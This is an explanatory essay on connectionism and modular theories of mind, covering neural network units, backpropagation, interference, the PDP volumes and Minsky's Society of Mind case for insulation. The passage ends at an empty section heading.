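# Connectionism and Modular Architectures of Mind

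## What connectionism and modularity mean

Connectionism is the view that cognition is the activity of networks of simple units, and that a network's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between its units. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, thought this view left out how the parts of a brain are insulated from each other, which he considered at least as important as how they connect. In the 2007 interview "What are Brains?", he remarked that one could argue that it is "even more important to know how things are insulated from each other", because too many connections would end in a traffic jam. The remark appears in Closer To Truth's *Minsky’s Society of Mind*, a summary of his views on the interview series' website.

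The question is whether a mind can be one fairly uniform network that learns whatever organization it needs, or whether it needs separate parts and something to keep them from disturbing one another. Minsky called this insulation, and he expected many of the parts to be networks themselves.

### Units, weights and layers

A unit is a rough stand-in for a neuron. It receives numbers from other units or from outside the network, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through a fixed function f:

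output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − θ)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and θ is the threshold. Activity in the sending unit excites the receiving unit if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In the oldest models, f is a step function, which outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Networks that learn by the method described below need a smoother function. A common choice is the logistic function, f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at s = 0.

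Take a unit with three inputs, weights of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, and a threshold of 0.3. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0.5 and 1. The weighted inputs are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.6, which add up to 0.4, and subtracting the threshold leaves 0.1. A step function converts this to 1, while the logistic function converts it to 0.525, just above its midpoint of 0.5. If the third input, which is inhibitory, drops to 0, the total after subtracting the threshold rises to 0.7 and the logistic output to 0.668.

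Most networks stack their units in layers. Input units hold the data, output units hold the answer, and hidden units lie between them. In a dense network every input passes through all the weights. The units all compute much the same function, so a network that reads aloud must differ from one that recognizes faces mainly in how its weights are set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* draws the same inference about human abilities. *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990) similarly defined connectionism as the attempt to embody knowledge in numerical weights on a network's connections.

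Hidden units matter because some properties of an input do not show in any one part of it. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a network with six input units, each on or off, that had to report whether the input pattern was symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence either way, so adding up the inputs does not help. The network solved the problem with two hidden units. Each hidden unit's weights on the left half mirrored those on the right with the sign reversed, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. Within each half the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensured that no other pattern cancelled. The output unit was on by default, and a hidden unit switched it off whenever the two halves did not cancel.

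### Learning by small changes

The network learned those weights in 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, using backpropagation, the procedure that gave the 1986 paper its title. Backpropagation starts from small random weights. The network computes an output for an example, layer by layer, and the program measures how far this output is from the desired one. The program then works backwards from the output layer to calculate how the error would change if each weight alone changed slightly. It adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, making larger adjustments to weights that affect the error more. It repeats these steps many times over many examples. The procedure can get stuck at a setting where every small change increases the error, even though better settings exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely did much harm in practice.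 They also wrote that the procedure, in the form they gave it, was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

The unit from the worked example shows what one such step does. Suppose that its output for the inputs 1, 0.5 and 1 should have been 1 and not 0.525. With a step size of 0.1, the rule moves the weights to about 0.812, 0.406 and −0.588 and lowers the threshold to 0.288. The same inputs now give 0.535, a little closer. (The second weight moves half as far as the others because its input was half as strong.)

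We can give the same unit a second task, which is to output 0 for the inputs 1, 0 and 0. The training step on the first task raised the output for these inputs from 0.622 to 0.628, making the unit slightly worse at the second task, because both tasks depend on the first weight and the threshold. This is a small example of interference. It is easy to fix here, because some weights suit both tasks and alternating training between the two will find them. It is much less clear what happens when thousands of tasks share the weights, or when examples of an old task are no longer available for training. A connectionist can answer that a larger network trained on all the tasks together will be able to learn them all, whereas Minsky's instinct was to protect some of the weights from change.

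### Four meanings of "module"

Broadly, a module is a part of a system that does a particular job and whose components interact much more with each other than with the rest of the system. This definition covers at least four different properties, and arguments about the mind often switch between them.

- Separate wiring: many connections run inside the part, and few or none cross its border.
- Specialized function: the part matters a great deal for one kind of task and little for others.
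- Closed access to information: while it works, the part cannot draw on what the rest of the system holds. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this the chief mark of a mental module and called it encapsulation.
- Separate learning: practice on one task changes this part and leaves the others as they were.

A system can have one of these properties without the rest, and another network from the 1986 paper is an example. Rumelhart and colleagues drew up two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to activate the units for the right relatives. Twenty-four input units stood for the people and twelve for the relationships. The people units fed six hidden units, the relationship units fed another six, and the network combined the two kinds of information only in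 the next layer. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network also got the remaining four right.

The group of six units that encoded people was a module in both its input wiring and its function. It also had closed access, because no information about the relationship could reach it while the network was computing an answer. But it did not learn separately from the group that encoded relationships. The same output error was used to adjust the weights of both groups, so training on a fact about aunts could change how the network encoded Colin.

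All six units in that group had connections to the same 24 inputs, and nothing in the design distinguished them. By the end of training, one responded mainly to whether a person was English or Italian, another to the person's generation, and a third to the branch of the family. Functional specialization can therefore appear without any difference in wiring. Finding a part of a brain or network that matters for only one task shows specialization, but the other three properties need separate evidence.

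Separate learning can also occur without separate wiring. An engineer can freeze half the weights of a dense network and train the other half on a new task while signals still flow through all of them. Performance on the old task may still suffer because its signals now pass through some weights that have changed, so protecting weights does not necessarily protect abilities. Separate wiring can likewise exist without specialization. Two copies of one network, trained separately on the same task so that an engineer can average their answers, share no connections but do the same job.

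Minsky's notion does not match any one of the four. He used "agent" for a simple mental process and "agency" for a group of agents considered by what it accomplishes. He supposed that the brain keeps its different kinds of representation in different agencies, though the neural structures behind them need not be entirely separate in space. Agencies would use one another's results with little access to how they were produced, and the agencies that manage others would work from summaries. This is closest to closed access, though Minsky meant limited access and Fodor meant none. Insulation is broader still, since it covers anything that keeps one part from disrupting another during learning or use.

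### A short history

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described networks of all-or-nothing threshold units with fixed connections and showed how these networks could carry out propositional logic.

In *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, Minsky says that he and Dean Edmonds, a fellow graduate student, built a network that learned in the summer of 1951, with a few thousand dollars from the Air Force. They called it SNARC (Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator). Akst reports in *Machine, Learning, 1951* that it had 40 artificial neurons. They were wired together at random, and a knob on each neuron set the chance that it would pass on an incoming signal. After a reward, electric clutches turned up the knobs on the neurons that had just taken part. SNARC could imitate a rat learning a maze, but in the chapter *Smart Machines*,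 Minsky (1996) recalled that it could not solve some problems and that larger networks sometimes did worse.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, developed in the late 1950s, learned to classify patterns by changing its weights only after mistakes. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on single-layer machines of this type. Many researchers took the book as a case against neural networks in general, though Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) argues that its results did not require this reading. Network research then became marginal until 1986, when backpropagation offered a way to train hidden layers. Today's language models are large trained networks, often with many billions of weights, and some route each input to a few of many subnetworks.

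### A different question from symbols against networks

This history makes it easy to confuse the dispute with an older, louder one between supporters of symbols and supporters of networks. On the classical view, thinking is the manipulation of strings of symbols by rules, much as a digital computer runs a program. Connectionists replace the symbols and rules with graded activity and weights. Olazaran counts Minsky and Papert among the symbolic researchers in the quarrel over the perceptron, so a reader who sees Minsky criticizing connectionists in 1990 or 2007 may well suppose that he was still defending symbols against networks.

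The two questions are independent. A system made entirely of neural networks can still be strongly divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Risto Miikkulainen, who in 1993 championed a collection of neural network modules that pass patterns of activity to one another, with one serving as a memory. Symbolic systems, meanwhile, can lack effective divisions. Minsky observed that rule-based programs looked modular because a programmer could repair any failure by adding another rule. As the rules accumulated, each new one became more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways, a form of interference that doesn't depend on connection weights.

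Minsky criticized the connectionists of his day for wanting to build learning systems with as little architecture as possible. He thought the symbolic camp was too rigid and too concerned with logical consistency, and he wanted machines that combined both kinds of representation under some form of management. He called for "Insulationism" as a counterweight to connectionism when discussing how systems solve hard problems. Such a system must try an alternative, follow it some way, and return to where it started, so it must store half-finished states without mixing them up. Minsky thought that smart systems would need both components, and he called the antagonism between symbolists and connectionists "not a valid technical issue".

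Minsky pointed out that the brain contains hundreds of different kinds of neural net. He thought anyone building learning machines out of nets would probably have to design different types for remembering stories, for geometrical structures, for cause and effect, and for chains of reasoning. He granted that one huge net might in principle learn to do all of this by itself, since human brains came out of a single long search of that sort. But he objected that this search had taken evolution a billion years and an astronomical number of lives.

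## The connectionist case that knowledge lies in the pattern of connections

In January 1982, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, began meeting to work out what networks of simple units could explain about the mind. They called their approach parallel distributed processing (PDP), and their two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) became connectionism's standard text. It contrasts PDP with the usual picture of memory, in which the mind stores a copy of each item and later retrieves it. A PDP network stores only weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. With the right weights, it can re-create a whole pattern of activity from part of the pattern or from something associated with it.

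Such a network has no separate lookup step, because passing signals through its weights already applies its knowledge. It can learn only by finding better weights. The San Diego group thought these two facts explained many things that people do easily but the computer programs of the time did badly.

### Many weak constraints at once

McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton begin *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* with an everyday example of reaching for an object. McClelland was typing at his terminal and wanted to pick up a small knob on the desk near a coffee cup. His forearm came off the keyboard, dropped between the terminal and the edge of the desk, and turned about 90 degrees just in time to miss the cup, so he grasped the knob with his hand upside down. The position of the cup, the shape of the knob, his starting posture and the anatomy of his arm all helped determine the movement,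 and the reach would have failed if he had not accounted for every one of them.

Language works in a similar way. We understand that the speaker is flying in "I saw the grand canyon flying to New York" and that the sheep are grazing in "I saw the sheep grazing in the field". The grammar allows either reading of each sentence, so we use what we know about canyons and sheep to choose. How we hear a word also depends on its neighbours. McClelland and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which Isenberg and three co-workers played listeners a sound halfway between "to" and "the". Listeners tended to hear "the" before a word like "joke", which people think of first as a noun, and "to" before a word like "drive", which they think of first as a verb.

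These examples were aimed at modular theories of mind. McClelland (1996), in *Integration of Information*, recalls that in the early 1980s many researchers attributed key aspects of cognition to autonomous modules. Noam Chomsky held that syntax was autonomous, David Marr proposed that the visual system computes the properties of surfaces separately from each kind of cue, and Fodor defended modularity in general. The sheep and canyon examples are evidence against a strong version of this view, in which syntax reaches its final answer without help from meaning. They are compatible with a part of the brain that specializes in syntax, as long as other parts can influence it while it works. A defender of encapsulation can also reply that a sealed grammar module produces both readings and something outside it picks one.

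An earlier model of word recognition by McClelland and Rumelhart shows how a network can combine many clues. It has units for the strokes of letters, units for each letter in each of four positions, and units for whole words. Units that are consistent with each other have excitatory connections, and competing units inhibit each other. Suppose the display shows W, O and R clearly, followed by a smudged letter that could be R or K. At first the units for R and K in the fourth position both become active. But "WORK" is the only word that fits all four positions, so its unit becomes more active than the other word units and excites the unit for K, which then suppresses the unit for R.

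The same network can also identify letters in strings that are not words. When the second letter of YEAD is smudged so that it could be E or F, no word unit dominates, but the units for YEAR, BEAD, DEAD, HEAD and READ all become partly active and support E. The network therefore favors letter sequences that are normal in English, although nobody gave it a spelling rule.

Rumelhart and McClelland describe this process as settling into a solution rather than calculating one step by step, and they thought it was the brain's main way of computing, partly because neurons are slow. Neurons work on a scale of milliseconds, roughly a million times slower than the components of a 1980s computer, yet people recognize a scene or retrieve a memory in a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for about a hundred steps in sequence. A conventional program could do very little in a hundred steps, so the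 brain must do many things at once in each.

### Finding a memory by its contents

People can retrieve a memory from almost any part of it. To show how a network might do this, McClelland invented two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks, and listed each member's age, education, marital status and criminal occupation. His network has a unit for every member and a unit for every property, with excitatory connections between each member's unit and the units for his properties. Units for incompatible properties, such as being single and being married, inhibit each other.

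If we activate the units for "Shark" and "in his 20s", the network settles on Ken, the only member who fits both, and fills in his other properties. A wrong clue weakens the right answer but does not change it, unless the whole description then fits somebody else better. If we remove the connection recording that Lance is a burglar, activating his unit still activates the "burglar" unit. This happens because the Jets most like him in age, schooling and marital status are all burglars, and their units become partly active along with his.

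The network can also retrieve what is typical of the Jets as a group. Of the fifteen Jets, nine are single, nine are in their twenties and nine left school after junior high. Activating "Jet" alone makes those three properties dominate, even though no Jet has all three. The network produces this summary on demand, so nobody has to store one for each gang in advance, and it does the same for combinations of properties that nobody anticipated.

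A guess based on similar cases can be wrong, as Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledge. The network would have classified Lance as a burglar even if he had been the only bookmaker among his friends.

### Two memories in the same weights

Each gang member still has his own unit. Rumelhart and McClelland made a bolder proposal, to store memories as distributed representations, with no unit reserved for any item. They illustrate this with a pattern associator, a network that learns to produce one pattern when it receives another. It uses the same sixteen weights to link the sight of a rose to its smell and the sight of a steak to its smell. The version below follows the same design, with patterns chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

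There are four input units for sight and four output units for smell, and every input connects to every output. Activity can be 1 or −1. The patterns are:

- rose: sight x₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1), smell y₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- steak: sight x₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1), smell y₂ = (1, −1, −1, 1)

The learning rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. It changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Storing both pairs gives the weights

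W = ¼(y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ)

The weight from an input to an output is a quarter of the sum of two products, one from the rose and one from the steak. The four weights into the first output are (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), and those into the second are (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). The weights into the third and fourth outputs are the same two rows with the signs reversed. Both memories contribute to every weight, including the zeros, where their contributions cancel.

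If we now present any pattern p, the output is

Wp = ¼(x₁·p)y₁ + ¼(x₂·p)y₂

The dot stands for the overlap between two patterns, which we find by multiplying them element by element and adding the results. The rose pattern overlaps with itself by 4 and with the steak pattern by 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The sight of the rose therefore produces exactly the smell of the rose, and the sight of the steak produces exactly the smell of the steak.

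This memory tolerates noise and damage. Suppose the fourth input fails, so that the rose arrives as (1, 1, 1, 0). The overlaps are now 3 and 1, and the output is (1, 0.5, −1, −0.5). Every sign is still right, but two values are weaker. If we instead cut the connection from the first input to the first output, the first output falls from 1 to 0.5 for both the rose and the steak. The cut slightly weakens both memories but destroys neither. Rumelhart and McClelland call this graceful degradation, and they saw the same gradual decline in Alzheimer's disease. In a conventional program, by contrast, one broken instruction can ruin every process that uses it.

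The trouble starts when the inputs resemble each other. Let the steak look like (1, 1, 1, −1), which overlaps with the rose by 2. After we store both pairs by the same rule, the sight of the rose produces

y₁ + ½y₂ = (1.5, 0.5, −1.5, −0.5)

The rose's smell now includes half of the steak's. Engineers call this crosstalk, and it is the simplest form of interference. A threshold on each output could still recover the right signs here. But if three stored items each overlapped with the rose by half, they could together contribute 1.5 against the rose's 1, and any output on which all three disagreed with the rose would have the wrong sign.

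The same leakage also produces generalization. When a network that has learned only the rose receives (1, 1, 1, −1) for the first time, it responds with half of y₁. This is the right smell at half strength if the new object is another variety of rose, but an error if it is a steak. The calculation is the same in both cases, and nothing in the weights distinguishes a useful resemblance from a misleading one.

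Rumelhart and McClelland point out that Hebb's rule stores a set of patterns accurately only if they do not overlap, and that rules which correct errors do not have this limit. Such a rule can find weights that recall both the rose and the look-alike steak exactly, provided that the network keeps practising both. However, the two sights differ only in the fourth input, so the network must rely on that input alone to tell them apart. Removing the crosstalk therefore makes the network less tolerant of noise, because if the fourth input fails, the output is an even blend of the two smells.

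A designer who agrees with Minsky might give each object its own sixteen weights. This would eliminate crosstalk, but it would also prevent any generalization from one object to the other, and the system would need a way to select which set of weights to use. Shared weights work better than separate ones when similar inputs usually require similar outputs, but worse when they often don't.

### Learning in place of design

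The rule that stored the rose adjusts each connection using only the activity at its two ends, so no programmer or supervisor has to set it. If the network is trained on many slightly different roses, the random differences cancel out and the weights come to reflect the average rose.

Most machine learning research at the time used programs that compared examples and formulated explicit rules, and their designers had to make delicate decisions about when the evidence justified adding a new rule. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted the network to behave as though it knew the rules without storing them explicitly. Such a network can partly learn a regularity, because the learning consists of many small changes in the weights. For example, they trained a larger associator to convert English verbs to the past tense, and it began to add "-ed" to verbs it had not been trained on.

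The networks did learn, but their designers chose the units, the way of coding the inputs and the number of layers, and built a different network for each task. Rumelhart and McClelland write that they did not yet think they could produce a "supermodel" connecting all their areas of work, and describe what they had as a family of related models. Their successes in 1986 therefore showed that one learning method could serve many tasks, but no one had tested whether one set of weights could serve them all.

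### Rules as approximate descriptions

If a network follows no rules, connectionists need to explain why rules describe its behaviour so well. Rumelhart and McClelland compare rules and networks to Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory. Newton's laws are simpler to use and nearly always accurate enough, but they are an approximation, and physicists know where they fail. On this view, rules of grammar are likewise useful summaries of what many units do together.

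They considered a rival comparison, which many of their colleagues preferred. Programmers write in a high-level language such as Pascal, and a compiler translates the program into low-level instructions. On this view, the mind's real program may be written in rules, and networks merely carry it out. They replied that the two levels match exactly only because somebody wrote the program at the high level first. If the brain is "programmed" at the level of connections, there is no reason to expect any set of rules to match it exactly.

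Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, turned this into a precise hypothesis. He granted that people sometimes follow rules step by step, as a beginner in physics does when working through a textbook method. He attributed this to a "conscious rule interpreter". Perception, fluent speech and the intuitions of experts he attributed to an "intuitive processor", and here he made three claims:

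- The state of the processor at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and equations containing the weights determine how that state changes.
- A concept that we use consciously corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.
- In general, a complete, formal and precise account of the processor is practicable only at the level of the units, which lies below the level of concepts.

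His example is the past-tense network. We describe its task with words such as "go" and "went", but the network works with a very large number of fine features of sound, such as a rounded sound between one made at the front of the mouth and one made at the back. It represents "go" as a pattern over these features. The network can be described in terms of words and rules, but that description will be incomplete, informal, or accurate only under idealized conditions.

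The third claim matters most, because without it a supporter of symbols could accept the other two and say that networks are just new hardware for running rules. Smolensky conceded that this, if true, would be a real defeat for the research he and many other connectionists were pursuing. He presented connectionism as motivated by a hunch, after programs built on explicit rules had proved brittle, and he thought a substantial test was probably at least a decade away. He also thought it far from clear that connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level thinking, an objection that Fodor and a colleague pressed in the same year.

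Smolensky's thesis is about the level of detail at which a correct explanation must be given, and it leaves open how many networks a mind contains. Each of Minsky's agencies could be a network of Smolensky's kind. But the thesis does count against identifying modules by taking concepts from grammar or psychology and assuming that some part of the brain corresponds to each, because the boundaries of our concepts may not match any boundaries in the network.

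### What the PDP volumes grant to modules

The PDP volumes allow for a network divided into modules. Rumelhart and McClelland define a module by its wiring, and they stress that this definition "admits all gradations of modularity", so a set of units can be a module to a greater or lesser extent.

They disagreed with Fodor about where modules come from. In their view, a person's genes supply a starting pattern of connections, experience changes it, and any modules an adult has result from both. A region that evolution has prepared for one task can take on another if the person's environment never requires the first, and other regions can sometimes take over from a damaged one. They allowed that reflexes and other low-level mechanisms seemed to be wired in advance, and that reasonably well-defined regions of the brain might have fairly specific roles, particularly in the early stages of processing.

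They also preferred to think of subsystems that "modulate" one another, each constraining what the others do, and rejected the idea of a central executive that calls on the other parts as a program calls its subroutines. In this they followed the Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, who found that many areas of the cortex contribute to any complex ability and that some ability usually remains after damage to any one of them, including the frontal lobes.

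One mechanism in the volumes comes close to what Minsky meant by insulation. In 1981, Hinton designed a network that could recognize a letter at any of several orientations. One group of units registers strokes as they fall on the retina, and another registers them as they would look if the letter were upright. Several sets of connections link the two groups, one for each possible rotation, and mapping units open one set and leave the others closed. When the orientation is unknown, the network can try all the rotations at once and settle on the letter and the rotation together. But it handles only one letter at a time.

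Rumelhart and McClelland regretted that last restriction, because letters processed one at a time cannot help to identify each other. But they conceded that crosstalk seemed to be a general property of PDP networks that process several patterns at once. They counted this in the theory's favour, since people make similar errors, which theories that let many rules run in parallel without interference could not explain.

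Both sides thus accepted several interacting networks and knew that shared connections cause errors, but they differed over how much the networks should influence each other by default. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted as much mutual influence as possible and resorted to sequential processing only when a task required it. Minsky thought that a mind with many abilities would need barriers to such influence nearly everywhere.

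They also noted that the brain has perhaps hundreds of kinds of neurons, while most of their models had only one or two kinds of unit, and they called this an approximation. Minsky, who emphasized the brain's hundreds of kinds of neural net, would have said that they had left out the main point.

### The argument from scale

The later case for connectionism rests more on what happened as networks grew than on the rose and steak example. In 1969 Minsky and Papert doubted that networks with hidden layers would be worth much, partly because nobody knew how to train them. Backpropagation later provided a way to do so. In the 1988 expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, they instead warned that success on small problems was a poor guide to success on large ones.

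The warning was reasonable at the time. The symmetry network of 1986, for example, relied on weights in the ratio 1:2:4 for its six inputs. Each additional pair of inputs doubles the largest weight, so a 40-input version using the same method would need its largest weight to be 524,288 times its smallest. Small changes to small random weights are unlikely to produce such precise ratios.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general case for scale in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while. The programs that eventually did best relied on search and learning, two general methods that keep improving as computing power gets cheaper. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex for us to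 build in by hand, and that we should build in only the methods that can discover them.

Yuxi Liu's history *The Perceptron Controversy* applies this reasoning to Minsky and Papert. Liu argues that connectionism declined because of technical limits on scaling and revived when backpropagation lifted them, and concludes that Minsky and Papert's prediction about scaling failed. The record clearly supports this conclusion, since very large networks now translate, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject, and they learned to do so through the kind of small adjustments that Minsky and Papert expected to stall.

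This is strong evidence against the claim that a general learning method would break down on large problems, and against dividing a mind by hand along lines that seem natural to its designer. It is weaker evidence against dividing a mind at all. The systems Sutton praised have considerable structure. The Go program AlphaGo combined trained networks with a separate search procedure, and Sutton noted that vision networks still use convolution, which restricts each unit to a small patch of the image. We also cannot infer from a comparison between a small network and a large one how a divided network of the large size would have done with the same data.

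A large network's success also does not show what kind of organization it has learned. A symmetry network with 40 inputs can keep all its weights small if it has 40 hidden units. It can assign two of them to each mirrored pair of inputs, one to respond when only the left input is on and the other when only the right one is. Backpropagation may or may not find this solution, but if it does, the network will have divided its task into twenty separate comparisons that are combined only at the output. The designer's diagram would still show a connection from every input to every hidden unit, and only the values of the weights would show that most of them had fallen to zero.

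## Minsky's case that insulation matters as much as connection

Minsky did not expect a large network to divide its work so neatly by itself, and he thought that the learning networks of the 1980s had no good way of forming barriers between their parts. This view was based on a theory he had worked on since the early 1970s, at first with Papert, and published as *The Society of Mind* in 1986. He set out its implications for neural networks in *ONR Final Report 1988* (Minsky, 1988), a report on the research to its sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research.

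### From a robot to a society of agents

*Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces Minsky's society of mind theory to a robot that Minsky, Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. The robot used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. It needed hundreds of small programs for tasks such as moving, seeing and grasping, and no single method worked well alone. It could rarely make out an object's shape from the camera image, so it had to combine the image with knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. In 1962 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had recommended that a problem solver should be "a single personality" that carries one context from goal to goal. Minsky and Papert found that ordinary seeing and grasping produced far too many subtasks for a single problem solver of this kind.

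In the main example of *The Society of Mind*, a child builds a tower using an agency called Builder. Its agents find a block, pick it up and put it on top, and they can build a tower only by working together.

### Using other agencies without understanding them

Specialized agencies have trouble communicating. An agency that deals with colours and one that controls the hand need different kinds of representation, so neither can interpret the other's internal states. Minsky thought the problem gets worse as agents get simpler, because an agent that does very few things probably does nothing that corresponds to what another agent does.

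His answer was that agencies do not need to understand each other. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines exploitation as one agency making use of another's activity without understanding how it works, and calls this the most common relationship among agencies. The main mechanism is the K-line, an agent whose only job is to switch on a particular set of other agents. When a child recognizes an apple, K-lines formed during earlier encounters with apples switch on some of the agents in the colour, shape and taste agencies. The part of the mind that recognized the apple only has a connection to agents that were active when the child tasted apples before, and contains no description of the taste itself.

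Agencies that exploit each other will also compete for the hands, the eyes and other limited resources, so further agencies have to manage them. A manager could not cope with every detail of its subordinates' work, so Minsky supposed that it works only with summaries that the subordinates prepare. Each subordinate's own managers likewise work with summaries from still smaller parts. He used the name B-brain for a part of the brain that is connected only to another part, the A-brain, and not to the outside world. A B-brain can detect that the A-brain is repeating itself or has got lost in details, even if it does not understand the problem that the A-brain is trying to solve.

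Minsky also assumed that each mental process works, at any moment, within a limited range of levels of detail, which he called a level-band. For example, the process that decides exactly where to put the next block can try several positions without disturbing the plan to build a tower. With level-bands, and with summaries that keep small details from the managers, direct connections are necessary mainly between neighbouring levels.

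### When agencies disagree

A pattern associator that cannot distinguish a rose from a steak produces a blend of the two smells. Minsky thought that a mind should usually avoid such blends. In *Conflict*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, he imagines that the child also has an agency called Wrecker, which knocks towers down. If there is no tower, Wrecker may activate Builder to get one. Eventually the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder, and an action halfway between building and smashing would serve neither.

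Minsky's noncompromise principle is that when two agencies conflict, it may be better to ignore both and hand control to a third, independent one. In his *Glossary of Terms*, Minsky explains how this could happen without anyone deciding it. The longer an agent's subordinates remain in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. If the agency in charge of playing with blocks cannot settle the conflict between Builder and Wrecker, some other activity, such as eating, will take over.

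*Papert's Principle* (Minsky, 1988), an excerpt from the book, applies the idea to a child comparing quantities, for example the amounts of liquid in two glasses. One agent, Tall, responds when the liquid stands higher, which suggests that there is more of it. Another, Thin, responds when the column is narrower, which suggests that there is less. Adding up the two pieces of evidence with weights would make the answer depend on the weights, and it might well be wrong. Minsky instead puts an administrator called Appearance above the two agents. It answers "more" if only Tall is active, "less" if only Thin is active, and nothing if both are. When it gives no answer, another agency decides, such as one that registers whether anybody has poured liquid in or out. The excerpt is named after Papert's hypothesis that children often advance by finding new ways to manage skills they already have, rather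 than by acquiring new ones.

Silence helps only if another agency has better evidence. Otherwise, a weighted sum may be the best available guide. Minsky accepted this, and wrote that the conditions of life constantly force us to make decisions that amount to "ceasing to think".

### Why a large mind needs few long connections

If each of a million agents had a connection to every other, the brain would need about 500 billion connections. If the agents were instead divided into a thousand agencies of a thousand agents each, connecting every pair within each agency would take about 500 million connections, a thousandth as many. Adding a single link between every pair of agencies would take only half a million more.

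Minsky thought that brains must have some arrangement of this kind, since their wiring already takes up most of their mass. He compared it to an n-cube computer, in which 2ⁿ processors have n links each, so doubling the number of processors adds just one link to each. He went further for machines that reason with common sense, conjecturing that the number of connections per processor will approach a fixed limit as the machines grow.

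Minsky gave several reasons for thinking that insulation matters as much as connection. Agencies with different internal representations have little use for direct connections to each other's interiors. New skills mostly develop out of older ones by specialization, so the largest-scale connections should resemble the branches of a tree. He also drew an analogy with Claude Shannon's theorem about Boolean functions, which take several true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. Shannon proved that, in general, the circuits for such functions grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Engineers rarely meet this problem, because the functions people care about are nearly always built up from simpler ones. Minsky suspected that meaningful knowledge is similar, and that theories of computation exaggerate how much wiring it needs because they consider the worst case or treat all cases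 as equally likely. But he had no formal theory to replace them, and in 1990 he wrote that his arguments suggested the conclusion without proving it. He expected dense connections to remain necessary at the lowest levels, where agents learn to detect simple patterns.

Minsky argued that associations between remote ideas are often peculiarly indirect, passing through seemingly arbitrary images and memories. A person may get from an umbrella to a prime number by way of a rainy day at school. This was his reply to the objection that people can associate any two ideas, however remote, which seems to require a path between every pair of agents.

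Besides avoiding accidental interference, Minsky wanted his wiring to give small groups of wires a meaning that other parts of the mind could learn to use. Designers can save connections by letting many agents share a bundle of wires and attaching each agent to a random selection of them. In *Distributed Memory*, another section of the book, he grants that this produces very few accidental interactions but considers it a bad idea, because no wire in the bundle would mean anything by itself. That would make it very hard for one agency to learn to exploit another.

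### The gene that serves both heart and brain

Minsky used an example from evolution to show what happens without insulation. Suppose a mutated gene produces a substance S that comes to play a vital role in both an animal's heart and its brain. At first this is an advantage, because one substance serves both organs, and natural selection spreads the gene. But from then on, the heart and the brain can no longer improve independently. Earlier selection has already made S the best available compromise, so any change in S that improves one organ will almost certainly harm the other.

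Some invented numbers make the trap easier to see. Let s be a property of the substance, such as how long it stays active. Suppose that the heart works best at s = 2 and the brain at s = 6:

heart = 10 − (s − 2)², brain = 10 − (s − 6)²

If the animal's success depends on the sum of the two, the best value is s = 4, where each organ scores 6 and the total is 12. A mutation to s = 3 raises the heart's score to 9 but lowers the brain's to 1, and the total falls to 10. Mutations that raise s lower the total in the same way, so selection holds s at 4 even though neither organ is near its best.

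A copying error that duplicates the gene provides a way out. If one copy serves the heart and the other the brain, a mutation of the heart's copy from 4 to 3 raises the total from 12 to 15. Further mutations in that direction also raise the total, as do mutations of the brain's copy towards 6, and both organs can reach a score of 10. Minsky described the original peak as an artifact that existed only because an accident had tied together two unrelated problems.

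The two copies provide insulation only once they act in different places. If both still acted in both organs, changing either would disturb the heart and the brain together.

Minsky returned to the example in a filmed interview in 2011. In Web of Stories' *A theory of why evolution is a slow process*, he credited the idea to the geneticist Susumu Ohno, who wrote *Evolution by Gene Duplication*, and added that hundreds of genes must serve both organs. In the next part, Web of Stories' *Biological plausability for the Society of Mind theory*, he told how Ohno had traced the groups of vertebrae in the spine to successive duplications. Minsky concluded that we can assume the Society of Mind theory to be "basically correct".

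That goes too far. Gene duplication explains how separate parts can arise and why an evolving species benefits from them, and this explanation resembles Herbert Simon's argument that complex systems evolve more easily when they consist of nearly independent parts. But it does not show which parts of a mind are separate. Learning also differs from the example because a network with many weights may have a setting that suits both of its tasks, as the three-input unit at the start did, whereas the animal had only one number, s, that had to suit both organs. Minsky's trap arises only when no such setting exists, or when the learning procedure cannot reach it by small steps.

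### Too much interaction and too much insulation

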